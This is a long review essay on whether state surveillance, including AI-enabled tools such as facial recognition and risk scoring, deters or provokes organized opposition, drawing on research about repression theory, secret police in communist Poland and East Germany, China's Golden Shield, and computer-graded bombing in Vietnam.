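# Does AI-Enabled State Surveillance Suppress or Provoke Organized Opposition?

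## How repression can deter or provoke opposition

State surveillance is a government's systematic collection of information about the people it rules. Authoritarian governments have long used informers, opened mail and tapped telephones to find their opponents. Over the past two decades, many have added street cameras, facial recognition, phone and internet records, and software that scores people by how dangerous they seem. These tools serve *repression*, which is state action that makes opposing the government harder or more dangerous, from monitoring and fines to detention and killing. They are aimed at *organized opposition*, meaning collective action against a government, including protests, strikes, underground networks and insurgencies. Whether they reduce opposition or provoke it depends partly on the new technology but mostly on how repression affects opposition, a question political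 scientists have studied since the 1960s without settling it.

In *State Repression and Political Order*, Davenport (2007) reviewed some forty years of statistical work and reported that every study of the question had found that governments respond to challenges with repression. Davenport called this the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness". Studies disagree about how repression affects dissent. Among the works Davenport lists, Hibbs (1973) found that repression lowered dissent, while Francisco (1996) found that it raised it. Muller (1985) found dissent highest at middling levels of repression, and Gurr and Moore (1997) found no effect.

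*Deterrence or Escalation?* (Lichbach, 1987) models an opposition group as a rational actor choosing between peaceful and violent tactics. If the government represses peaceful tactics, the group uses them less and turns to violence. This is an example of *displacement*, a shift of opposition to another form, place or time. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether repression worked, even from accurate counts, depending on whether they count only marches or only bombings. In Lichbach's model, whether total dissent rises or falls depends on the concessions the government offers alongside repression. Consistent policies reduce dissent, and erratic ones increase it.

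More recently, Zhukov (2023) argues in *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)* that government violence increases opposition at low and moderate levels but reduces it at extreme levels, once rebels can no longer find recruits. The evidence comes from Chechnya and from a pooled analysis of conflicts inside 71 countries. This pattern matches Muller's, which is encouraging, but the level of violence at which opposition starts to fall differs between conflicts, so the finding offers little guidance about any particular one. It also concerns physical force, so it provides little evidence about the effects of cameras.

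Protest often grows after a crackdown because it was already growing. Sun, Tyson and Ritter (2024) therefore use the word *backlash* only for participation that would not have happened unless people had seen the repression and drawn conclusions from it. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened that same week without the crackdown.

Governments' continued use of repression does not show that it works. In *The States Must Be Crazy*, Davenport and Loyle (2012) examined fifteen American police agencies' records on the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist organization, from 1968 to 1973. The agencies kept repressing the group despite short-term failure. Davenport and Loyle attribute this to a long-term plan to eliminate the group and to particular officers' crusade against Black radicals.

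### Selective and indiscriminate repression

Asking who gets punished makes some of the disagreement easier to handle. *The Logic of Violence* (Kalyvas 2006), a study of how armed groups control civilians in guerrilla wars, classifies violence by how the perpetrator decides guilt. Violence is *selective* if the perpetrator tries to establish what an individual did, and *indiscriminate* if the perpetrator judges people by their family, village or ethnic group. Selective violence can still be widespread. By one estimate, the Vietcong, the communist insurgents of South Vietnam, selectively assassinated as many as 50,000 people in about fifteen years. As an example of indiscriminate violence, Kalyvas cites a March 1944 notice in which the German occupiers of Greece threatened to hang three residents of the nearest village after any act of sabotage. They would not do so if someone arrested the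 saboteurs within 48 hours or if it turned out that the villagers had actively discouraged them.

A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Let q1 be the chance that the government punishes a person for opposing it, q0 the chance that it punishes the same person for staying quiet, and C the cost of the punishment to that person. Opposing then carries an expected cost of q1 × C, and staying quiet carries one of q0 × C. Only the gap between them can deter anybody:

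**deterrent = (q1 − q0) × C**

The part in brackets is the *selectivity* of repression. Suppose C is 100, and the police catch 30% of opponents and wrongly punish 2% of everyone else. The deterrent is 28. If the government then sweeps whole districts and imprisons 40% of opponents and 38% of everyone else, it punishes more opponents than before, but the deterrent drops to 2. When q1 equals q0, the deterrent is zero, however large C is.

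Repression can even make joining the opposition safer than staying out of it. Kalyvas draws on Jan Gross's history of Poland under Nazi rule, where this may well have been the case. The occupiers terrorized people almost regardless of what they did. Members of the resistance often had better identity papers than other people and had rehearsed their answers to police questions. Their organization could hide them or give their families money for bribes. People outside it tended to assume that their innocence would get them released, and took fewer precautions.

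The formula leaves out anger. People oppose the government when the benefit of doing so, including the satisfaction of acting on a grievance, exceeds the deterrent, and repression can increase both. Kalyvas lists five mechanisms that make indiscriminate violence backfire, including emotional reactions to unfair punishment and the protection that a rival organization can offer to those who join it.

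The probabilities in the formula are also the ones people perceive. Kalyvas argues that a government can seize people more or less at random and pretend it had evidence, and as long as the public is convinced, the effect is the same as if the evidence were real. Conversely, accurate targeting that looks arbitrary to the public will not deter much.

It is less clear how far this applies to a peacetime police state. In a civil war, frightened people can join the other side. Kalyvas allows that random violence "may work for a dictator" who has no such rival, because people with nowhere to turn may become passive. The proposition that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive covers only civil wars, and Kalyvas calls even that a conjecture because controlled comparisons are lacking. *Killing Civilians in Civil War*, a later book, lists statistical studies for and against this proposition.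 The claim that selective repression deters opposition has somewhat firmer support, at least in theory. *The Political Economy of Death Squads* (Mason and Krane, 1989) concludes from a model of individual choice that even killings by death squads may reduce active support for the opposition if they are carefully targeted.

According to *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2004), the main reason to use indiscriminate violence, even if selective violence works better, is that it takes fewer resources. Selective violence requires finding out who did what, while burning a village requires only knowing where it is. Better surveillance could make it easier to find out who did what. In terms of the formula, it could let a government raise q1 and lower q0 at the same time.

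### Preventive and reactive repression

Repression also differs in timing. *Preventive* repression targets organizers before they mobilize, and *reactive* repression responds to a protest already under way. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the contrast with two episodes in Zimbabwe. In March 2011 the authorities heard of a planned opposition march, arrested organizers and put riot police on the streets, and no march took place. In August 2018, after a disputed election, soldiers fired on crowds and beat protesters while foreign journalists filmed them. The United States expressed concern about the first episode and imposed sanctions after the second.

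Repression can be preventive or reactive, and either kind can be selective or indiscriminate. A curfew is preventive and applies to everyone, while arresting one organizer the night before a march is preventive and selective. Tracing individual marchers from video footage a week later is reactive and selective. Surveillance can help with all of these, but it matters most for preventive, selective arrests, because before a protest happens there is little other evidence of who is planning it.

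Early arrest can also suppress opposition without frightening anyone, by keeping the arrested person from taking part. Whether that person's absence matters depends on how others decide whether to join.

### Hidden opinions and the size of a crowd

People who dislike their government often pretend otherwise, which the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) uses this idea to explain why the fall of communism in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including dissidents. Kuran argues that East Europeans, by hiding their dislike of the system, misled one another about the chances of an uprising and made weak governments look invincible. Public opposition could grow explosively once enough people lost their fear of showing what they thought. In an earlier and more formal paper, Kuran (1989) asks why revolutions look inevitable afterwards when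 so few people expected them. Part of his answer is that the revolution itself reveals the hidden discontent.

The underlying model comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must join before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. An instigator has a threshold of 0, and a cautious citizen may have one of 80% or 90%.

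In a group of ten people with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the person with threshold 0 protests alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, until all ten are protesting. If the police detain the person with threshold 1 beforehand, the first person still protests, but the other eight stay home because each needs to see at least two protesters, even though they are almost as willing to join as they were the day before.

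Suppose instead that the detention angers the remaining nine people, lowering every positive threshold by one. Their thresholds are now 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8, so all nine join and the arrest has reduced the protest by only one person. This outcome requires widespread anger. If only the person with threshold 2 is angered, that person joins the instigator, but the protest stalls at two because the next person will join only after three others have.

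The effect of an arrest also depends on whom the police detain. If they had detained the person with threshold 9, the other nine would still have marched, even if the arrest had angered no one. To stop a protest with preventive arrests, the police need to know whose absence would keep others from joining, but people under a dictatorship keep their thresholds to themselves.

Granovetter's general version covers a crowd of any size. If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

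**r(t + 1) = F(r(t))**

and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter's own example has 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, all of whom riot. Replace the person with threshold 1 by someone with threshold 2 and a single rioter breaks a window while 99 people look on. The two crowds hold practically the same opinions. So a quiet square is poor evidence of a contented population, and a small change in what police do can have a very large effect or none.

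People wait for others to act partly because, as Granovetter notes, the risk of arrest falls as a riot grows. Facial recognition ought to weaken that protection, since software can identify people in footage of a large crowd afterwards. Everyone's threshold for joining would then rise. This is an inference from the model, and it could fail if people doubt that the police will follow up on thousands of names.

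### Why simple correlations mislead

Governments repress where they expect trouble, so repression can seem to provoke protests even when it prevents them. For example, police in one city might expect ten protests this year, detain organizers, and see six, while police in another expect two, do nothing, and see two. Repression has prevented four protests in the first city, yet that city still has three times as many as the second. Researchers can also mistake a repressive place for a free one, because there may be no protests or arrests to record where a threat is so credible that nobody dares to organize.

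*Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (Ritter and Conrad 2016) focuses on this selection problem. Preventive repression stops less determined groups from protesting, so the protests that occur come from unusually determined people. Other groups stay at home because they expect a violent response. In both cases, recorded protests are a skewed sample of the opposition.

To estimate how protest affects repression, Ritter and Conrad used rainfall as an *instrumental variable*, one that affects the outcome only by changing the supposed cause. Heavy rain keeps people from demonstrating, and it should not otherwise change a government's willingness to repress. They matched daily rainfall to protest and repression in 1,159 African provinces from 1990 to 2012 and in 48 American states from 1974 to 1995. Where a government was likely to repress preventively, they found that protest had no significant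 effect on the repression that followed. Protest increased repression, as the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness" holds, only where preventive repression was unlikely.

Ritter and Conrad's study has two weaknesses. It assumes that police work just as hard in the rain, which Ritter and Conrad defend by arguing that the officials who give the orders are not outside themselves. It also has no direct measure of prevention and, as Andirin and colleagues point out, uses the strength of a country's democracy as a proxy. In addition, the study uses rain to estimate how protest affects repression, which is the reverse of the question here.

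Measuring how repression affects protest requires something that changes repression for reasons unrelated to local politics. Suppose an old administrative boundary leaves villages on one side with ten more informers each than villages on the other side, and the villages with more informers have two fewer protests each. If the boundary affects protest only through the informers, each informer prevents 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 protests. This estimate depends on that assumption, which no statistical test can fully establish, and it applies only to the kind of repression that the boundary changed.

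In a *natural experiment*, circumstances outside the researcher's control assign a policy in a way that resembles chance. China created something close to a natural experiment when it introduced the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system, in different counties at different times. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) compared the change in counties that had completed the system with the change over the same period in counties that had not. The system increased arrests of political activists and spending on public security, and it reduced spending on welfare and other public goods. Counties that feared unrest might have built the system sooner, so Xu ran further tests to address that possibility. Because the study measured the government's actions, it shows that targeted repression replaced benefits, but not whether opposition fell.

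To measure prevention, Andirin and colleagues reasoned that a government intent on it will block any protest it sees coming, so the protests that still happen should be the ones nobody forecast. They built a monthly index for countries around the world from security alerts that a risk-management firm sent to its clients between 2010 and 2019, scoring a country as preventive in months when no alert announced a protest in advance. A country where nobody wants to protest would get the same score, so they checked that their results held after accounting for whether protests occurred. When rising world prices for a country's export commodities increased government revenue, prevention increased but violent suppression did not. Only suppression predicted foreign sanctions, which gives governments with money a reason to prefer prevention, the form of repression that leaves the fewest records.

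### The four steps of AI surveillance

In Xu's account, a government trying to prevent opposition lacks information about individuals. Citizens who hide their political views, a practice called preference falsification, hide them from one another, which hampers protest, but also from the ruler. A ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from people with mild complaints has to win general goodwill by providing public services, whereas a ruler who can tell them apart will find it cheaper to arrest the committed few.

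AI surveillance addresses this problem in four steps: collecting data, identifying people, predicting risk and intervening. China's Golden Shield developed roughly in that order. Its first phase built population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring. The second added street cameras, and later work introduced facial recognition and analysis of very large datasets.

Collecting data became cheap mostly because people carry phones, pay electronically and talk through networks that the state can tap, and because cameras cost little. AI contributes less, by turning speech and video into searchable records.

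Software greatly reduces the work of identifying people. An officer can watch a few screens and recognize a few faces, while software can compare every face that passes a camera with a national photo database and link the match to a phone and an address. This ability raises q1 for anyone who joins a protest, and it lowers q0 if the police use it to release bystanders.

Prediction means ranking people by how likely they are to cause trouble before they have done anything. This used to require analysts who read files and knew the district. Now a model can score millions of people overnight, and language models can analyze their messages too, but the predictions are not necessarily more accurate. Xu assumes that surveillance reveals who the radicals are. But people who know that the state reads their private messages may falsify their preferences there, as they already do in public, and more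 thorough surveillance would then produce less reliable data.

AI helps least with intervention. A computer can block a train ticket, freeze a bank account or send a warning by text message, but detention still requires cells and officers who obey orders. If a government adds enough of both to act on every alert, the police will also detain people whom the earlier steps flagged by mistake. Because serious organizers are rare, even a fairly accurate system flags mostly people who are not organizers, and each one the police detain raises q0.

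## Secret police in communist Poland and East Germany

The communist governments of Eastern Europe used officers and informers, rather than software, to search for organizers. After 1989, researchers gained access to many of the secret police files and could compare the number of officers or informers in a town with how its residents behaved.

Hager and Krakowski's 2024 correction to *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* removed the best support for the claim that surveillance provokes protest. The original 2022 article had reported evidence of this effect from the Polish files.

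### Officers, priests and strikes in Upper Silesia

The original article covers Upper Silesia, an industrial region of southern Poland with 297 municipalities. Hager and Krakowski counted the secret police officers posted to each municipality each year from 1945 to 1989. Only 49 ever had any. Officers recruited and supervised the local informers, so the number of officers roughly indicates the size of the whole network.

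Hager and Krakowski measure protest using 276 strikes between 1980 and 1986 by groups aligned with Solidarity, the independent trade union that grew into a mass movement against the government. They measure sabotage using the *subbotnik*, a day of Saturday work that was officially voluntary but compulsory in practice. Officials recorded the value of this work per resident from 1975 to 1979. Because people could sign the attendance list and then do nothing, Hager and Krakowski interpret a low value as a sign of shirking.

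One more officer was associated with 0.16 standard deviations more protest in comparisons of the same municipality over time. (A standard deviation is the typical spread of a measure, here across places and years.) One more officer was also associated with 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage, but that figure comes from comparing different municipalities.

Police may send officers where they expect strikes. To get around this, Hager and Krakowski used Catholic priests as an instrumental variable. From 1946 the regime pressed priests into spying, often by threatening to reveal compromising information about them. Some of these priests gathered secrets in confession that the police could use to blackmail parishioners into informing. In the Katowice area the network grew from two informers to fourteen in the first two months of 1952. The Church decided where priests served, mainly to fill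 vacancies, and most were in their posts before the recruitment drive began, so whether a town had a priest the police could recruit was close to random.

The police could still have tried harder to recruit priests in restless towns, but neither earlier unrest nor the number of officers before 1949 predicted where the spy priests were. The method also requires that a priest recruited in the 1950s affected strikes in the 1980s only through the surveillance network he helped build, which is harder to check. Using this instrument and a set of control variables, Hager and Krakowski estimated that an extra officer raised protest by 0.154 standard deviations and lowered sabotage by 0.128.

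Hager and Krakowski drew on 20 interviews and 62 dissidents' testimonies to explain the increase in protest. One explanation is anger, the emotion that dissidents most often connected with surveillance in their testimonies. The other is that when anybody might be an informer, people have a reason to prove that they are not. Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice in 1977 without knowing that an opposition group met there. Its members suspected him of working for the police and asked him to take part in a public hunger strike. He did, and they let him join the group. Surveillance could thus push people to stop hiding their opinions, the reverse of preference falsification.

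Hager and Krakowski attribute the fall in sabotage to protest leaders, who they say kept their followers disciplined so that the government would have no pretext for using force. Solidarity chapters did police their members' behaviour, but the union dates from 1980 and the sabotage figures stop in 1979. Perhaps earlier protest groups did the same. A simpler explanation seems to be that people shirked less where somebody might be watching. Hager and Krakowski doubt this, partly because the pattern also holds where officers had no instructions to monitor sabotage, but workers are unlikely to have known the officers' instructions.

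### What the correction changed

An instrumental-variable estimate has two stages. The researcher first predicts the number of officers in each municipality from the presence of spy priests and from controls such as population and wealth, then relates protest to that predicted number. The controls belong in both stages, but Hager and Krakowski had included them only in the first.

Large towns may have both more officers and more strikes. If population helps to predict the number of officers but is left out of the second stage, the estimated effect of the police will include some of the effect of town size. In the corrected results, municipalities with more people did have more protests.

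| Effect of one more officer, in standard deviations | Controls in first stage only | Controls in both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 0.154 (standard error 0.018) | 0.038 (standard error 0.050) |
| Sabotage | −0.128 (standard error 0.013) | −0.171 (standard error 0.048) |

The corrected protest estimate is about a quarter of the old one and no longer statistically significant. Its 95% range runs from about −0.06 to 0.14, so the data fit a moderate increase in protest, no change, or a small decrease. Hager and Krakowski point out that the corrected analysis has few observations (216 municipalities) and could easily miss a real effect. The sabotage result became stronger, but in a variant that uses only the priests on whom compromising information survives, neither the protest estimate nor the sabotage estimate is significant after correction.

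The comparison of municipalities over time and the testimonies remain as evidence. In the comparison, the police may have added officers in towns where strikes were already building, which is the problem that the priests were supposed to solve. The testimonies show that surveillance made some people angry enough to act, but people who became dissidents are a poor sample of everyone whom the police watched. Even among them, one man's friends said that fear had paralysed him and that he had stopped working for the union. It is still plausible that surveillance provoked protest in Poland, but the evidence that it discouraged small, private acts of resistance is now stronger.

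### Dictatorships with and without secret police

*Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024), a much wider comparison, finds less protest where there are secret police. It covers 111 non-democratic countries from 1962 to 2010, with 3,251 yearly observations. It counts an agency as secret police if it targeted political opponents, answered directly to the ruler, kept its members and operations secret, specialized in political intelligence and used violent methods such as torture or disappearances. Its protest score combines eight existing datasets and reflects both whether protest occurred and how intense it was.

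Choulis and colleagues then compared each country's protest in years with and without secret police. They controlled for events that affected all countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War, and for population, income, civil conflict, coup attempts and protest in neighbouring countries. Having secret police was associated with a protest score 0.27 lower. The scale has no natural unit, but they note that this is a larger drop than South Africa saw after its first multiparty elections in 1994, which gave the protest movement there what it wanted.

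The estimate is less precise when the comparison is limited to years within a single regime. Much of the evidence therefore comes from periods when one regime replaced another, when much besides the secret police was also changing. The definition also includes torture and disappearances, so the study cannot separate the effect of surveillance from that of violence.

The cross-national estimate can be reconciled with the Polish findings, even the original ones. Poland had a secret police throughout the period, so every town in Upper Silesia lived under one. The existence of such an agency could frighten a whole country even if an additional officer in one steel town made its workers angrier. Still, the cross-national estimate is more relevant to a government choosing whether to have a secret police at all, and it points to suppression.

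### The Stasi's informers and its prisoners

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, was the extreme case. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that it had around 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s. The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's documents, gives about 189,000 informers for 1989. The higher figure probably includes openly loyal citizens who helped the Stasi but rarely spied for it. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on colleagues, friends and sometimes spouses. The Stasi usually chose its informers itself and turned away volunteers.

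Most Stasi employees were not pursuing dissidents. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the branch responsible for churches, culture and the "political underground" had just under 1,500 full-time staff in October 1989, less than 2% of the ministry's employees.

When the Stasi had a vague suspicion about someone, it opened an identity check. If it found what it considered real evidence of hostility, it opened a fuller case. That could end in prison, an attempt to recruit the suspect, or a programme of covert harassment called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. Officers sent anonymous love letters to break up marriages and had informers spread rumours inside opposition groups. They got people demoted, or entered suspects' flats and removed things to make the suspects feel out of control. Some victims killed themselves.

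When the Stasi secretly broke up an organizer's marriage, it could take the organizer out of action without giving neighbours anything to be angry about. But because the Stasi's role was hidden, the breakup didn't warn others against organizing, as a prison sentence could. The Stasi had some reason to worry about public anger. Choulis and colleagues cite Steinert and Dworschak's finding that political imprisonment in East Germany spurred protest.

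Steinert (2023), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, asked whether the Stasi imprisoned fewer people where it knew more about them. The argument uses two measures of how well a government chooses its targets:

**precision = real opponents punished ÷ all people punished**

**recall = real opponents punished ÷ all real opponents**

Suppose a county has 100 suspects, of whom 20 are real opponents. If the police know little and are determined to miss nobody, they might imprison 50 people and catch 15 of the opponents. Precision, the share of prisoners who are opponents, is then 30%, and recall, the share of opponents who are imprisoned, is 75%. With better informers, they might imprison only 18 people and catch 17 opponents, which raises precision to 94% and recall to 85%. Steinert expects what he calls power-maximizing regimes, which would rather punish an innocent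 person than overlook an opponent, to arrest fewer people but catch more opponents as their information improves. He expects regimes that mainly want to keep their costs down to arrest more people as they learn who their opponents are. That might reconcile his argument with Xu's finding that arrests of activists rose when China introduced the Golden Shield.

Steinert tested the argument with county records from 1983 to 1988, measuring how much the Stasi knew mainly by the number of informers for each person under an identity check. Counties with more informers, by this measure or per resident, had fewer political prisoners the following year. Moving from low to high infiltration was associated with about five fewer imprisonments. Counties with more informers per resident also had more decomposition measures, but that result is not statistically significant in several robustness checks.

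Heavily watched counties may have had fewer prisoners because fewer people there dared to do anything. Steinert thinks this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since East Germans seldom knew who the informers were, let alone how their number varied between counties. A further test uses the strength of West German television signals, which influenced where the Stasi placed informers. Its result is consistent with the main one, but it adds little because Western programmes could also have changed what viewers thought and did. If fear caused the pattern, the study is evidence that surveillance deterred opposition, but if the cause was better targeting, it shows little about how much opposition there was.

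### Distrust and its long aftermath

The Polish hunger striker proved himself in public and joined the group, but one East German group had no way of screening people who wanted to join. In Zócalo Public Square's *The Wounds Left By Surveillance*, a former dissident recalls that its members therefore always kept it small and sometimes put newcomers off. They planted false information to see who would pass it on, and once searched a bag someone had left behind. They never found out who the informers were, and their suspicions were almost always wrong.

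That evidence covers one group, but Lichter and colleagues found similar damage in survey data collected after East Germany had ceased to exist. Their method relies on the fact that the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their territory, even though the country was highly centralized and its districts had no legislative powers. Two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore have similar people and economies but different numbers of informers.

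Lichter and colleagues compared such pairs. The characteristics of a county's own residents might still have affected how many informers it had, so they used the average informer density in the rest of its district as an instrument. They then followed people over time, grouping them by where they had lived in 1989 even if they later moved. Before the war, the counties that were later watched more heavily had not differed noticeably from their neighbours in voter turnout, unemployment or votes for extremist parties.

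On average there were 38 active informers for every 10,000 residents. An increase of about 14 informers per 10,000 residents, or one standard deviation, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations in survey responses from 2003 and 2008. It also reduced the share of people who intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points, political interest by 0.26 standard deviations, political engagement by 0.18 standard deviations, and monthly income by 84 euros. The journal version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), also reports lasting losses of trust and income.

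The share of informers differed between neighbouring counties by 0.149 percentage points across a district border and by 0.121 inside a district, so the design depends on fairly small contrasts. It also measures people who were free to vote and join parties, and nobody ran such a survey on willingness to oppose the East German government. But an opposition movement needs people who trust one another and take an interest in politics. If trust and political interest were still lower fifteen years after the last informer had filed a report, they were presumably lower still while the informers were at work.

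### What the Stasi knew in 1989

*A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021) describes the uprising of June 1953 as the only major political unrest in East Germany before 1989, and the government survived it because Soviet troops intervened. The Stasi expanded greatly afterwards, but it was not the only reason the next 36 years were quiet. People also remembered the Soviet troops. By 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall, about 2.7 million East Germans had left for the West, including many of those who might have led an opposition.

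The Stasi noticed the crisis when it came. Walter Süß reconstructs the ministry's last decade from its own files in a volume of the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*. Before the local elections of 7 May 1989, the Stasi knew in detail that civil rights groups planned to observe the vote count. The groups did so and proved that officials had falsified the results. Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, had ordered that any countermeasures be invisible to outsiders. His officers could therefore do little in East Berlin, where many Western journalists worked. In Leipzig, out of the journalists' sight, the authorities detained 72 people on election day, but the fraud still became known.

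Mielke also misunderstood some of what he knew. In June he told his officers that the West was directing the civil rights groups and that Western governments wanted slow change in Eastern Europe, not sudden revolutions. He was right about the second point. He concluded from both that there was no cause for pessimism.

Mielke's analysts did better. That summer thousands of East Germans were trying to leave through Hungary, whose reforming government was opening its border with Austria. In a report completed on 9 September, the Stasi blamed the ban on travel, shortages of goods, worn-out factories, overbearing managers and news reports that bore no resemblance to daily life. Most of those leaving were not enemies of the system, and many had been active in public life until they gave up on it. A few days earlier Mielke had offered to present these causes to the Politburo, the small committee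 that ruled the country. Günter Mittag, standing in for the sick party leader Erich Honecker, postponed this and cut the discussion short. The Politburo did not return to the subject in the following weeks. More than 41,000 people left illegally in September.

More informers would not have helped, because the Stasi could describe the grievances, but removing them would have required the Politburo to change its policies. At the start of October, Honecker instead closed the border with Czechoslovakia, although the Stasi had warned him about the reaction at home. People turned back at the border fought the police in nearby Dresden for days, and more and more residents joined them. Local party leaders and clergymen negotiated a peaceful end to the fighting, against the wishes of the regional Stasi chief.

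Police were still beating demonstrators in East Berlin and other cities during the state's fortieth-anniversary celebrations, and on 8 October Mielke ordered his officers to update their arrest lists. The authorities in Leipzig planned to break up the next evening's march by force as well, but about 70,000 people came. The local leaders did not want to attack a crowd that large without explicit backing from Berlin, which did not arrive. Egon Krenz, the party secretary who could have given it, was busy plotting to remove Honecker. The march ended peacefully, and Süß writes that demonstrators controlled the streets from then on.

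The threshold model from the previous section fits that evening well. The Stasi could use its files to identify many individual critics, but the files were little help in making marching dangerous once 70,000 people marched together. After each peaceful march, people who had stayed at home could see that the next one would probably be safe. Eight days after that evening, the Politburo removed Honecker. According to notes taken at the meeting, Mielke told him that they could not start shooting with tanks. Süß attributes this more to Mielke's fear that the unrest would spread to factory workers than to a change of heart.

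Soviet tanks had put down the 1953 uprising in East Germany. But the Soviet leadership declined to invade Poland in December 1981, partly for fear of Western sanctions, and under Mikhail Gorbachev it let its allies choose their own course. This allowed Hungary to open its border, and East Germany's attempts to bring Hungary back into line failed for the same reason. Gorbachev also strongly advised Krenz, East Germany's new party leader, against using force. Some security officials considered a state of emergency in late October, but the East German leadership was unwilling to risk it. The government had always been able to count on Soviet troops, but now it had to rely on its own police, whose morale was already poor after Dresden.

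The Wall opened on the night of 9 November. Four days later Mielke told parliament that he loved all people, and his own staff sent in dozens of letters of protest, one complaining that he had exposed the ministry to ridicule. On 4 and 5 December angry citizens occupied the ministry's local offices. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the staff did not resist violently.

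## Bombing and shelling in Vietnam and Chechnya

The Stasi usually knew whom it was punishing, but armies fighting an insurgency often know only roughly where their enemies are, and a bomb or shell aimed at a village can hit anyone who lives there. In the deterrence formula, this brings the risk of staying quiet (q0) close to the risk of opposing the government (q1), so such attacks should deter very little. The Vietnam War is a good test of this because detailed records survive of both the bombing and its aftermath. It is also an early case of algorithmic targeting, since American planners chose where to bomb partly by using scores calculated by a computer.

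### A computer grade for every hamlet

In 1967 the American and South Vietnamese governments set up the Hamlet Evaluation System to track how secure the countryside was from the Vietcong. At first, American advisers graded each hamlet, a cluster of houses within a larger village, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure) based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that these grades did not always match actual conditions, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system.

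Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, describe how the revised system worked. From July 1969, advisers and local officials answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy. For each of 19 topics, a mainframe computer started by treating the five grades, A to E, as equally likely, then used Bayes's rule to update their probabilities after each answer. It scored the grades from 5 for an A to 1 for an E, averaged the scores weighted by the probabilities, and rounded the result to a whole number. Finally, it combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into a single grade.

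Suppose one question is whether guerrillas entered the hamlet last month. The chance of a "yes" might be 5% in an A hamlet, 15% in a B, 40% in a C, 60% in a D and 80% in an E. After a "yes", the probabilities of the five grades change from 20% each to 2.5%, 7.5%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The average score is then 2.025, which rounds to 2, or a D.

In the real system, these percentages came from a survey of field officers, whose answers varied widely. The designers threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. The grades reflected large changes in security, but the details of the calculation were fairly arbitrary.

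Planners received only each hamlet's final grade, and they also considered enemy movements, friendly troop positions and the military region's goals. People still chose the targets, as with many later AI targeting systems. But more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence, and commanders scheduled most of them in advance under a quota. A planner with many flights to assign and little fresh information had good reason to look at the grade.

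### Hamlets on either side of a threshold

Dell and Querubin used the rounding of hamlet scores as a natural experiment. A hamlet that scored 4.49 on a topic received a 4, while one that scored 4.50 received a 5, which could change the final grade even though the two hamlets were practically identical.

Dell and Querubin first had to recover the unrounded scores, which the computer had never saved or printed. The advisers' answers survived on data tapes because of a subpoena in a lawsuit involving IBM, and Dell and Querubin found the probability tables among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. They recalculated the scores and compared hamlets that scored just below a threshold between two grades with hamlets that scored just above it.

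The grade affected the bombing. In the following quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher just below a threshold than just above it. The average share was 28%. Over the rest of the American war, the gap was 4.4 points and the average share was 26%. Being just below a threshold could therefore serve as an instrumental variable for bombing.

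Dell and Querubin estimated the effect of bombing, in essence, by dividing the gap in an outcome by the gap in bombing. Their results imply that Vietcong guerrilla squads were about 4.5 percentage points more common just below a threshold. Dividing that by the 4.4-point gap in bombing gives about 1.02, so going from no bombing to the average level (26% of months) raised the chance that a village had an active squad by about 27 points (1.02 × 26).

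This comparison works only if the grade affected hamlets through bombing alone. Dell and Querubin found no immediate difference between the two groups in ground operations, naval attacks, local militias or development teams. They also found that, before the grading, the groups were alike in almost everything they could measure, including Vietcong attacks as far back as 1964. The best check comes from a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to the planners. Hamlets just below a threshold had no more bombing afterwards than hamlets just above it.

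| Outcome | Average level | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Active guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Active Vietcong political network | 25% | +25 |
| Vietcong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 |
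| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

These effects are large but imprecisely estimated. The 95% range for guerrilla squads is about 5 to 49 points, and the results for attacks and civic groups are significant only at the looser 10% level. The advisers who answered the questions might also have slanted their reports to make bombing look necessary or successful. However, American army records show more ground operations over time near the more heavily bombed hamlets, which is consistent with worsening security there. Public opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers also suggest that security worsened.

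Insurgents moving in from elsewhere can't explain the whole increase, because the village squads were made up of local people. Dell and Querubin also didn't find that bombing one place made its neighbours safer. They think anger is the most likely reason bombing backfired, partly because the economic damage was weaker and came later. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, interviewed 2,400 defectors and prisoners. Vietcong volunteers reported grievances against the government more often than conscripts did.

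The grading system also caused some of the insecurity it measured. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, the advisers recorded the change in their next answers, and the lower grade led to more bombing.

Because the method compares hamlets near a threshold, it does not measure the effect of bombing targets that planners would have hit regardless of the grade, such as a Vietcong base they had located precisely. Its results apply to bombing with poor information, which may well be more common.

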